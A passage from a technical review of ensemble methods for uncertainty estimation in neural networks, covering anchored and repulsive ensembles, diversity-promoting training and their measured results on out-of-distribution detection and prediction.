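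One possible reason is the kernel for ReLU units, which output max(0, input). For a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the prior variance at an input is proportional to the input's squared length, so a point 10 from the origin has 10,000 times the prior variance of a point 0.1 from it. If an unfamiliar input lies near the origin, for example in a gap between two clusters, the ensemble members disagree little there even before training. Other units, such as those that output a cosine, give kernels that depend largely on the distance between inputs and are closer to the squared exponential kernel.

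Choosing such a kernel everywhere involves what D'Angelo and Henning describe as a trade-off between generalising well and being uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Knowledge that helps a model generalise usually applies to all inputs. If an engineer knows that the answer is a straight line and builds this into the model, it will predict well far from its training data, and its low uncertainty there will be justified. However, engineers will no longer be able to use that uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs.

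That is a defect if the ensemble's disagreement is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. If it is meant to predict errors, the lack of disagreement does no harm as long as the line is correct. But if the true function bends outside the range of the data, every member will make much the same mistake, and their agreement will hide it.

### How closely do ensembles match exact inference?

Pearce and colleagues judged anchored ensembles by how closely their predictions matched those of the ReLU Gaussian process. On a data set of Boston house prices, the match improved as they added more networks and made them wider, though a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units. This is good evidence that anchoring approximates inference under the Gaussian process prior, but that prior may be poor for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

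They then compared methods on ten standard regression data sets. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a method assigns to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a method can score worse because of a bad prediction or a spread that is too wide or too narrow. The table shows seven of the ten data sets, in order of estimated noise.

| Data set | Deep ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Gaussian process |
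|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.38 ± 0.22 | 0.96 ± 0.13 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
| Naval | −5.63 ± 0.05 | −7.17 ± 0.03 | −10.05 ± 0.02 |
| Yacht | 1.18 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| Concrete | 3.06 ± 0.18 | 2.97 ± 0.02 | 2.96 ± 0.02 |
| Boston | 2.41 ± 0.25 | 2.52 ± 0.05 | 2.45 ± 0.05 |
| Protein | 2.83 ± 0.02 | 2.89 ± 0.01 | 2.88 ± 0.00 |
| Song | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.62 |

Anchoring clearly helped on the first three datasets, where the labels have almost no noise and most of the uncertainty is epistemic. On the noisiest datasets, the deep ensemble beat even the Gaussian process. Pearce's group points out that the deep ensemble also learned how the noise varies from input to input, which the other two methods did not. The test examples all came from the training distribution, so these scores are not evidence about off-distribution inputs.

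In a separate experiment that did use unfamiliar inputs, Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They counted how often the ensemble gave some class a probability of at least 90%, averaged over five runs. The "edge" inputs are the unfamiliar ones closest to the training data.

| Ensemble | Training data | Edge | Photographs | Digits | Distorted | Noise |
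|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.3% | 58.1% | 30.1% | 10.4% | 36.4% | 4.5% |
| Weight decay | 63.4% | 42.9% | 11.5% | 7.2% | 34.2% | 14.3% |
| Anchored | 63.1% | 45.2% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 24.6% | 0.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because those ensembles were equally confident on the training data and almost equally accurate, at 87.8% and 88.0%. Anchoring made the ensemble much less confident on random noise and somewhat less confident on photographs, digits and distorted pictures. On the edge inputs, the anchored ensemble was slightly more confident than the one with ordinary weight decay. A cow on a beach is probably more like an edge input than random noise, since most of what the network has learned about pictures still applies to it, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that anchoring would catch that mistake.

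The random function that He and colleagues add to each member removes one source of error in the match. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays fixed during training, and the modified members are exact posterior samples from a Gaussian process with this kernel as its prior. In this limit, the added function can only widen a large ensemble's spread and does not change its average prediction, so the ensemble makes the same errors and only the amount of disagreement among its members changes.

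A wider spread is an improvement if ordinary ensembles are too confident, and He and colleagues say that no general rule predicts when this is so. Their experiments had mixed results:

- **Flight delays.** They trained on the first 700,000 flights of 2008 and tested on later ones. The modified ensembles were slightly worse when the test flights followed directly after the training flights and better when the gap was long.
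- **Digits and letters.** After training on handwritten digits, ensembles of ten made about 0.2 percentage points more errors on new digits. On a mixture of digits and letters, where every answer for a letter counts as wrong, their error was more than 15% lower than that of any other method among predictions with a confidence of at least 60%.
- **Photographs and house numbers.** After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and testing on a mixture of those and pictures of house numbers, there was no clear difference in how error related to confidence.

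The results on letters are strong, but those on photographs are a better guide to practice because the networks and images are closer to what engineers use. For classification, the researchers also had to choose how large to make the labels relative to the random functions. They found that this choice could improve performance on familiar inputs while worsening it on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse.

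*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* instead proposes drawing random functions from a prior and training a network to imitate each one from its values at the training inputs. A network's imitation error at a new input is the uncertainty estimate. The paper proves that these estimates never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate.

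For a function drawn from the prior, the posterior mean is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, and that error equals the posterior variance. The output of a poorly trained network therefore has an expected squared error at least as large. In the squared exponential example at a distance of ℓ, the best guess has an expected squared error of 0.63, while a network that always outputs 0 would have an error of 1. Bad training can therefore make the uncertainty estimate too high on average, but not too low.

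However, the estimate is conservative only relative to a Bayesian algorithm with the same prior. In the two-weight example, an uncertainty estimate of 1 at the input (0, 1) would satisfy the guarantee even if the true second weight were 5 and the squared error about 25. The networks are also trained to match random functions, not the task's labels, so the estimate cannot show that the real function is unlike anything the prior produces.

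### Putting knowledge into the prior

The obvious remedy is a better prior. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual independent normal prior on each weight only weakly limits the functions a network can learn, so the network can generalise in unforeseen ways outside the training data. They instead specify the behaviour they want directly, by adding noise to the current training inputs to create unfamiliar ones and training the network to give a wide range of possible outputs there. The resulting uncertainty estimates helped in choosing which examples to label next, and the method improved on earlier published results for predicting flight delays.

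This approach makes uncertainty rise around the training data by design, but the network learns to be uncertain only from the noisy inputs. Inputs that differ in other ways, such as a picture of a familiar animal in an unfamiliar landscape, may not resemble noisy training pictures. D'Angelo and Henning raise a similar difficulty about priors on weights. Researchers can choose weights that give a function the desired properties on a specified set of inputs, but the function may not have those properties on other inputs.

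Engineers who already have a rough theory of the problem can use it to set the ensemble's prior. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* does this for networks that replace slow simulations of materials. It derives the anchors from networks fitted to a simplified physical model with random settings.

To find out what such a prior over weights must contain, the researchers fitted 100 small networks, each with 7,801 weights, to functions from each of four artificial priors, using 100 networks per prior. Three of the priors had the same average function, 2x, and the same variance at each point, but different length scales. As the length scale fell from 0.8 to 0.05, the average variance of the weights rose about 37-fold, from 0.0018 to 0.067. For the most flexible prior, the variance in the last layer was more than ten times that in the first.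 Most anchored ensembles use a single variance for every weight, which cannot represent these differences.

Correlations between the weights mattered even more. Two weights may each vary a good deal across the fitted networks, but in a coordinated way that keeps the output close to a plausible function. Anchors with the right individual variances but no correlations lack this coordination, so the anchored functions lose much of the knowledge in the prior. The researchers therefore estimate the main correlations from the fitted networks and include them in the pull towards the anchors. This works only because all 100 networks for a given prior start from almost the same weights. Otherwise, the differences between the fitted weights would partly reflect where each network started.

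With a prior of this kind, disagreement away from the data does carry information about the task, because it reflects which physical settings the engineers are unsure of. The quality of that information depends on the physical model behind the prior. If the model omits a way the material can fail, no function drawn from the prior will include that failure, and the ensemble members are likely to agree on a prediction that ignores it.

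## What does repulsion between members add?

With random priors, each member's loss is independent of the other members' predictions, so two members with different anchors can still end up computing nearly the same function. Repulsion trains the members together. At each step, a member moves towards a better fit to the data and away from the members most similar to it.

D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed repulsion between members as a remedy for ensembles that stop improving as they grow because new members duplicate old ones. They also made the stronger claim that the right kind of repulsion turns an ensemble into samples from the Bayesian posterior. The members would then disagree as much as the data and the prior justify, and no engineer would have to choose the amount.

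### The repulsive update

Ordinary training changes a member's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the logarithm of their posterior. The repulsive update subtracts a second term:

change in wᵢ = ε × [ ∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ].

Here wᵢ is member i's weights, ε is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to wᵢ, and both sums run over all members. The kernel k measures how similar two members are, whereas a Gaussian process's kernel compares two inputs. D'Angelo and Fortuin mainly used exp(−d²/h), where d is the distance between the members and the bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The kernel's gradient points towards the other member, so subtracting it moves wᵢ away.

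The same formula works if the kernel compares the members' outputs instead of their weights. Suppose two members output 0.4 and 0.6 at some input, and h = 0.04. Then d = 0.2 and d²/h = 1, so the kernel is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Its slope is 2d/h times the kernel, or about 3.68. The sum in the denominator is about 1.37, because it includes each member's similarity to itself, which is 1. Each member is therefore pushed by 3.68/1.37, or about 2.69. The push is downwards for the member at 0.4 and upwards for the one at 0.6. With a step size of 0.01, the push alone would move the outputs to about 0.37 and 0.63.

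If the outputs were 0.6 apart, d²/h would be 9 and the push only about 0.004. Raising the bandwidth from 0.04 to 0.36 would increase the push at that distance to about 0.90, so the bandwidth strongly affects how far apart the members end up. D'Angelo and Fortuin set it from the median distance between members and kept adjusting it during training, which worked better than tuning one fixed value.

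### Why distance between weights can mislead

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. Consider a network with two hidden units and the output

3 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, 2x).

Swapping the two units gives 5 × max(0, 2x) + 3 × max(0, x), which is the same function. But the swap changes the list of weights from (3, 1, 5, 2) to (5, 2, 3, 1), so a kernel on the weights treats the two networks as different. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings, all giving the same function. In some networks, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

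Repulsion between weights can therefore push members into copies of one another. D'Angelo and Fortuin's alternative is to apply the repulsion in function space, where two members count as similar only if they give similar outputs. Nobody can compare two functions at every possible input, so the method uses a sample:

1. Compute every member's outputs on a batch of training inputs.
2. Apply the update to these lists of outputs, which gives the direction in which each member's outputs should move.
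3. Use the chain rule to convert that direction into a change in the member's weights.

The second step also needs a prior over functions. D'Angelo and Fortuin either estimate the one the prior over weights implies, which adds another approximation, or use a Gaussian process. Researchers have since tried other ways of comparing members. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), which confines the repulsion to the last layer, lists four: by their weights, internal features, outputs, and the gradients of their outputs with respect to the inputs.

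The idea comes from Stein variational gradient descent, introduced by Liu and Wang in 2016. That method also has a repulsive term, but each member follows an average of all the members' data gradients, weighted by similarity. Wang and colleagues adapted the method to function space in 2019. D'Angelo and Fortuin object to the averaging because members with similar weights may be moving toward different peaks of the posterior, and functions that are close on a small batch may be far apart elsewhere. In their update, each member follows only its own data gradient, as in a deep ensemble.

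### The argument that repulsion leads to the posterior

We can treat the members as a cloud of points in weight space with density ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far ρ is from the posterior π. It is the average of log ρ − log π over the cloud, and it is zero only when ρ and π match.

The members should move so that this divergence falls as steeply as possible. "Steeply" needs a way to measure how much the cloud has changed, and D'Angelo and Fortuin use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. The path of steepest descent is then called a Wasserstein gradient flow, and along it each point moves with velocity

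∇ log π − ∇ log ρ.

The first term moves members toward higher posterior density, as in ordinary training, and the second moves them away from regions where members are crowded. Together they make the density of members follow the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes particles that drift and diffuse. Its only stationary solution is the posterior. Repulsion replaces the random noise that some older methods add to every training step to reach the same distribution.

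A finite set of members has no density, so the method estimates one by centering a kernel on each member and adding the kernels up. The repulsive term in the update is the gradient of the logarithm of that sum. Differentiating the logarithm produces the division by Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ), and repulsion without this division would generally lead to a different distribution from the intended one.

### Where the argument weakens

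The density estimate becomes exact only with infinitely many members, and D'Angelo and Fortuin note in their appendix that the bandwidth must also shrink to zero. To see how much this matters for a single output, suppose that the posterior for the output in the example above is normal with mean 0.5 and variance v, and that h stays at 0.04. The data and the prior then pull two members together with strength d/(2v), and the members settle where this pull equals the repulsion between them.

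| Posterior variance | Distance between two members | Variance of two members | Variance of infinitely many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.046 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the pull is always stronger than the push, so the members collapse onto the same output. From the second row to the third, the correct variance grows 25-fold, but the variance of two members grows only about fourfold, because the push almost vanishes once the members are a few tenths apart. With infinitely many members, the variance is much closer to correct but still too small by h/2, or 0.02, because the humps blur the cloud and make it look wider than it is.

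An adaptive bandwidth partly solves the problem. With two members and h set to their squared distance at every step, the ensemble's variance settles at about 27% of the posterior variance. The spread is still much too small, but it grows in proportion to the true uncertainty. This may be one reason the adaptive bandwidth worked better.

Real networks are far from this simple case. In their largest experiment, D'Angelo and Fortuin used 20 members, each with several hundred thousand weights. Twenty members are too few to estimate a density accurately in so many dimensions, so the theorem explains the form of the update better than it predicts the size of the disagreement.

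Another difficulty with the function-space version is that it evaluates the kernel on batches of training inputs, where the members have labels to learn from and should mostly agree. In the earlier example with two weights, all four observations had inputs (1, 0), so the outputs on any training batch depend only on the first weight. Repulsion between these outputs pushes the members' first weights apart but doesn't affect their second weights. On the input (0, 1), which no observation resembles, the differences between members therefore depend only on their starting weights and the prior.

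A neural network shares its weights across inputs, so pushing outputs apart on the training data usually changes them elsewhere too. But the network's structure determines where and by how much, and the kernel does not measure those changes. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also objects that repulsion on the training data inflates uncertainty where a model should be confident, which harms accuracy. The normal example had the opposite problem, too little spread, so only experiments can show which effect is larger in practice.

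### The first experiments

D'Angelo and Fortuin started with small problems where they could sample the posterior accurately, though slowly, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In one, they fitted 50 small networks to a curve, with training points in two clusters and a gap between them. Ordinary ensembles and those with repulsion between weights were too certain in the gap. Both function-space methods, theirs and that of Wang and colleagues, came close to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior. In this case, repulsion on the training inputs produced sensible disagreement where there was no training data.

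In the other problem, 100 networks learned to classify points from five clusters arranged in a ring. Here Wang and colleagues' method was also overconfident away from the data. Only D'Angelo and Fortuin's function-space ensembles were confident near the clusters and uncertain elsewhere. Each problem used a single random seed.

They then tested the ensembles on images. One set was trained on Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, and had to recognise handwritten digits as unfamiliar. Another was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and had to recognise pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. The researchers scored each input in two ways, by the entropy of the averaged prediction and by disagreement, which is how far the members' probabilities lie from their average. They evaluated each score by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, so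 guessing gives 0.5. The table gives averages over five seeds, and its results for the repulsive ensembles use the simplest of three density estimates.

| Training data | Ensemble | AUROC by entropy | AUROC by disagreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.975 | 91.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | Repulsion in weights | 0.960 | 0.970 | 91.2% |
| Fashion MNIST | Repulsion in outputs | 0.971 | 0.980 | 91.3% |
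| Fashion MNIST | Varied penalties | 0.968 | 0.981 | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.736 | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion in weights | 0.838 | 0.735 | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion in outputs | 0.791 | 0.758 | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied penalties | 0.789 | 0.743 | 84.7% |

On the clothing images, repulsion in function space improved the results on both scores. An ordinary ensemble gave the digit lower entropy than the picture of clothing in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 2.9% for the repulsive ensemble. But varying the strength of weight decay between members worked about as well without any repulsion.

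On the photographs, function-space repulsion improved detection by disagreement, but it worsened detection by entropy, which also reflects each member's own uncertainty, by a larger amount. The other two density estimates gave almost the same result, with AUROCs of about 0.79 by entropy and 0.75 by disagreement. The ordinary ensemble's entropy detected the house numbers best, with an AUROC of 0.843.

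On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points with function-space repulsion, although D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improve on deep ensembles in accuracy and diversity. The drop fits the objection about repulsion on training data, but accuracy on the clothes rose slightly. Neither test resembles the cow on the beach, where a familiar class appears in an unfamiliar setting. The ensembles instead had to notice that none of their classes applied, as when one trained on clothes was shown a digit.

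These results date from 2021. Later comparisons with ordinary ensembles, mostly from the sciences, have found smaller effects.

### Later tests in the sciences

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares methods on a standard toy problem in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents, with a square in the middle missing from the training data. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was 0.060 for an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and 0.057 for a repulsive ensemble of the same size. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.052 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.041 for the repulsive one. The repulsive ensemble did better on both measures, but the differences are no larger than the variation between random seeds. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better still, with a Brier score of 0.047 and a calibration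 error of 0.032, so repulsion brought the ensemble only part of the way to the posterior.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues trained networks to tell real astronomical events, such as supernovae, from artefacts created by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one (*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026). On 4,820 labelled detections, repulsion in function space lowered the calibration error from 0.0535 to 0.0511 and left the Brier score at 0.065.

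They also checked whether the members disagreed more on detections that should be harder. The rank correlation between disagreement and signal strength was −0.290 for the ordinary ensemble and −0.271 for the repulsive one. (A value of −1 would mean that disagreement always rose as the signal weakened.) For supernovae, the correlation between disagreement and time from peak brightness fell from 0.221 to 0.198. One would expect both changes if part of the added disagreement had nothing to do with difficulty, but they are small and reported without error bars. A method that needs less computation, using two networks and randomly switching off some of their units during prediction, had a calibration error of 0.0375, lower than either ensemble's.

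Particle physicists have studied repulsion in more detail. They need quantities called amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is. Computing an amplitude exactly can be slow. Networks trained on computed amplitudes can estimate new ones quickly, but physicists have to know how far to trust the estimates. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* also mentions repulsive ensembles for calibrating energy measurements in the ATLAS detector at CERN and for estimating cosmological parameters.

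Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, used 1.1 million simulated collisions in which two gluons produce two photons and another gluon. Each member predicted an amplitude and estimated its own typical error. They could compute the true amplitudes, so they divided each member's actual error by the ensemble's spread. This ratio has a standard deviation of 1 if the spread is the right size, and the measured value was close to 1 with both a tenth of the training data and all of it. A Bayesian network with an approximate posterior was overconfident by a factor of about two when trained on all the data.

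That is a good result for the ensemble, but the same physicists found that the repulsive term made hardly any difference in their setup. The agreement also held only for single members. When they averaged many members and reduced the claimed uncertainty as if the members' errors were independent, the claimed uncertainty became too small, so the errors were not cancelling as independent errors would.

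*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer et al., 2025) varied the strength of the repulsion from 0 to 10, where 1 is the value the theory requires, and the amount of training data from about 13,000 to 880,000 collisions. The strength affected the uncertainties only in the smaller data sets. With more than about 100,000 collisions, an ensemble with no repulsion gave the same uncertainties as one with ten times the theoretical strength.

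This may be because the loss adds the average error per training example to a repulsive term divided by the number of examples, so repulsion matters less as data accumulate. That is right for inputs the data cover, because the posterior narrows there too. But the kernel compares outputs only on training inputs, so repulsion can affect unfamiliar inputs only indirectly, and any such effect also weakens.

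In the 2025 experiments, networks with a single hidden layer of 32 units strongly overestimated the largest amplitudes. Every member of a repulsive ensemble had this bias, so the average had it too, and training ten times longer did not help. Larger networks reduced the bias by up to a factor of 100. Repulsion spreads members over the functions that the network can represent and that fit the data reasonably well. If the network is too small to represent the true function, all the members can still be wrong in the same direction.

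Bahl and colleagues removed every collision between 160 and 240 GeV from the training data, then tested a repulsive ensemble on the full energy range. The members' spread rose inside the gap and returned to normal outside it. An approximate Bayesian network became less certain across the whole range, so the ensemble located the missing data better. The experiment did not include an ordinary ensemble, so it cannot show whether repulsion was responsible.

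The predictions inside the gap were still almost as accurate as elsewhere. They deviated on average by at most about one part in 10,000, and the estimated uncertainty was considerably larger than that. The amplitude is nearly flat in that range, so the networks could easily interpolate across the gap. The physicists expect much worse predictions where the amplitude varies more.

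## Can members be pushed apart without a sample of the new data?

A training term that compares members' outputs can only act on inputs that someone supplies. In the two-weight example, repulsion on the training inputs did not affect the second weight. Adding the input (0, 1) to the repulsive term, even without a label, would push the members' second weights apart. But to choose that input, an engineer would already have to know what the training data lacked.

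Unlabelled inputs from wherever the model will be used would help, and Lee and colleagues' method relies on them. Researchers without them have tried random inputs, altered copies of the training inputs and the hardest training examples. Others use no extra inputs and instead act on the members' gradients or weights.

Papers on these methods often report detection and prediction together, but the two are different. An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs if its members disagree more on them than on familiar ones. It predicts well on them if its combined answer is right. If five members label the cow on the beach as a camel, a dog, a horse, a boat and a cow, their disagreement marks the image as unfamiliar, but their combined answer doesn't identify the cow.

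### Random inputs

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, draw extra inputs at random from the whole range of possible inputs. The members then minimise

average training loss − γ × average variance of the members' predictions on the random inputs.

The number γ sets how strongly training favours disagreement. The researchers recommend the largest value that does not worsen predictions on held-out data from the training source.

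A short proof shows that uniform sampling is the safest choice when nobody knows which of N possible inputs the model will receive. In the worst case, the model receives the same input every time, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that case and uniform sampling is ln N. Any other way of sampling gives some input a probability below 1/N, so its worst-case divergence is larger.

The safest choice can still be a poor one. The paper's main experiment has about 32,000 possible inputs, so ln N is about 10, but for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, ln N is about 17,000. Images of random pixels look like static, and members can learn to disagree on static without disagreeing on any photograph.

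In that main experiment, ensembles of four networks predicted how strongly a protein binds to short DNA sequences. Jain's group trained them on 300 sequences for each of 38 proteins and tested them on the 10% of sequences with the strongest binding, which they had kept out of training. The average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 0.749 for an ordinary ensemble to 0.715, and it improved for 26 of the 38 proteins. Measuring the variance on the training inputs instead gave 0.733. However, random draws from only 32,000 sequences soon include most of the test sequences, though without their labels. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether disagreement spreads to inputs not used in training.

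A test on photographs gives stronger evidence. Networks learned to estimate age from 2,000 pictures of men and were tested on the oldest 10% of people. The score improved from 1.310 to 1.129. An older method, which discourages correlated predictions on the training data, reached 1.173.

Jain and colleagues report smaller prediction errors on unfamiliar inputs as well as an improved spread. They did not test detection. When they set γ too high, predictions on familiar inputs scored worse, and the ensemble became uncertain everywhere when fitted to a simple curve.

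One variant looks for inputs where the ensemble is overconfident. It moves each random input a small step in the direction that most reduces the variance of the members' predictions, then trains the members to disagree there. The basic method beat an ordinary ensemble on six of nine standard regression data sets, and this variant had the best average rank of all the methods across all nine.

### Altered and borrowed inputs

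Inputs close to the training data may be more useful than pure noise. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) adds noise to the training inputs, much as Hafner and colleagues did, and penalises each member by exp(−d²/2δ²), where d is the distance between the member's output and that of a reference network trained once on the ordinary data, and δ sets how far apart they should be. The hope is that uncertainty at the edge of the training data will spread outwards. But the penalty only separates members from the reference, so two members can move away from it in the same direction and still agree.

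*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses blur instead of noise. It blurs each training image with 30% probability and trains the members to give the correct labels on clean images and different answers on blurred ones.

*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* compares several kinds of extra input. The ensemble's members are ten output layers, or heads, on top of one trained image classifier whose other weights stay fixed. Training applies the repulsive update to the heads' outputs on an extra batch of images. The researchers tried using the training images themselves for this batch, training images with their patches shuffled to destroy the shapes, and unlabelled images from other data sets.

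The table gives the AUROC, averaged over ten runs, for telling familiar photographs from pictures of places or textures. It shows one of the two shuffling schemes. TinyImageNet is a set of small, varied photographs.

| Images used for repulsion | CIFAR-10: places | CIFAR-10: textures | CIFAR-100: places | CIFAR-100: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.911 | 0.899 | 0.788 | 0.856 |
| Training images | 0.447 | 0.420 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
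| Shuffled training images | 0.859 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.904 |
| None, five separate networks | 0.909 | 0.942 | 0.777 | 0.839 |

With repulsion on the CIFAR-10 training images, AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the heads disagreed more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. This is much worse than any result D'Angelo and Fortuin found with whole networks, perhaps because heads on fixed features have fewer ways to differ outside the training images.

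On CIFAR-10, repulsion on shuffled images did worse than no repulsion, so those results don't support the paper's claim that shuffled images work about as well as images from another data set. TinyImageNet helped in all four columns, but choosing it relied on a correct guess that the unfamiliar inputs would be natural images. Repulsion on textures, a narrower guess, raised the CIFAR-10 score for textures to 0.956 but lowered the score for places to 0.895. The researchers acknowledge that repulsion will not help if the extra images don't cover the kind of input the model later receives.

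All of these gains are in detection. Applying repulsion on TinyImageNet left CIFAR-100 accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.5% compared with 80.6% without repulsion. Five separate networks reached 83.3%.

Sharing one network among the members also limits what they can disagree about. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) points out that such members can differ in how much they rely on a feature, but not in which features they learned. If the shared network never learned the shape of a cow, no choice of extra images will produce a head that uses it. Heads can converge towards the same function during training, and *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) found that penalizing their outputs counters this better than penalizing their weights.

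### Hard training examples

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, look for substitutes inside the training set. Their members minimise

average cross-entropy + λ × average of (difficulty × disagreement penalty).

The penalty comes from an earlier method that needs an unlabelled set. It is low when one member of a pair gives a class a high probability and the other gives it a low one. The difficulty of an example is the ensemble's loss on it divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. If a batch of four examples has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5, so the three easy examples have a difficulty of 0.4 and the hard one has 6.8. If every loss were twice as large, as it might be earlier in training, the difficulties would be half as large. The pressure to disagree therefore grows as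 the ensemble becomes more reliable.

This could help when a spurious feature has exceptions in the training set. If a few cows stand on sand, members that rely on the landscape get those pictures wrong, and training then pushes the members apart on them. If every cow stands on grass, no picture is hard for this reason, so the method doesn't help. Ambiguous pictures are also hard. The ensemble disagreed most on pictures such as a cowboy hat that could also reasonably be labeled "comic book", so part of its disagreement reflects ambiguity in the labels.

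Two shortcuts make the method fast enough for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. Training compares only one random pair of members per batch, and it changes only the last two layers of a large pretrained network. With five members, one pass through the data took 53 seconds, compared with 585 seconds when every pair was used.

Rubinstein and colleagues propose the Predictive Diversity Score to turn disagreement into a detector. It adds up the highest probability that any member gives to each class. (Their formula also divides by the number of classes, which does not affect the ranking.) If one member gives "cow" 0.9 and "camel" 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Five members score 1 if they all give probability 1 to the same class, and 5 if each gives probability 1 to a different class.

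The next table gives AUROC for ensembles of five. "Confidence" means the highest averaged probability, and "diversity" means the new score. The corrupted images show ImageNet classes, while iNaturalist and OpenImages contain other classes. In the ensemble with varied settings, each member is trained differently, but without a disagreement term.

| Ensemble and score | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
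|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ordinary, diversity | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Varied settings, confidence | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Hard examples, confidence | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| Hard examples, diversity | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The last row has the best result in every column, but its results come from two different ensembles. The one that detected other classes was 82.9% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 85.5% for the ordinary ensemble. The one that detected corruption was 1.0% accurate. Its five members gave five different labels to almost every picture, familiar or not, and it worked as a detector only because the diversity score was somewhat lower on familiar pictures (3.98, against 4.16 and 4.46 on corrupted ones). A separate classifier would have to make the predictions.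 The researchers also chose both ensembles by how well they detected the unfamiliar test images, so the method still relied on such images, though not for training.

The choice of score matters as much as the training. When an ensemble was trained to disagree on hard examples, scoring it with mutual information gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.59, close to chance.

For prediction, the researchers trained for less disagreement and averaged the members' outputs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, accuracy rose from 39.9% for an ordinary ensemble of five to 43.0%. On ImageNet-R, which shows the classes as drawings, sculptures and the like, it rose from 46.3% to 48.7%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.1 percentage points. With 50 members, accuracy reached 50.6% on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R, but fell by about two points on ordinary images.

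The gain came from averaging, not from one member finding a clearly better rule. The best of the five members did no better on either set than the best member of an ensemble with varied settings. The ensembles that predicted best were not the best detectors. In another comparison, going from five members to 50 raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 42.4% to 50.1% but lowered the AUROC for OpenImages from 0.941 to 0.878.

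The ordinary ensemble in these tests was a weak baseline, because its members also differed only in their last two layers. Varying the training settings alone recovered part of the improvement. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the need for explicit diversity terms as still debated, especially for large models.

### Different features at the same points

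Two members can give the same answer to a training example for different reasons. The input gradient shows this, because it measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, add up the dot products of the members' input gradients over all pairs of members and all training points, and minimise

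classification loss + λ × sum of the dot products.

Near a training point, a member's output is roughly its output at that point plus its gradient times the distance moved. Suppose two members both output 0.9 at a training point, and their gradients there are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a dot product of 0. If the first feature falls by 0.5 and the second stays the same, the first member's output drops to 0.4 and the second's stays at 0.9. The members agree at the training point but differ around it, and no new inputs were needed to make them differ. The approximation holds only for small steps, so it doesn't guarantee that the members will disagree far from the data.

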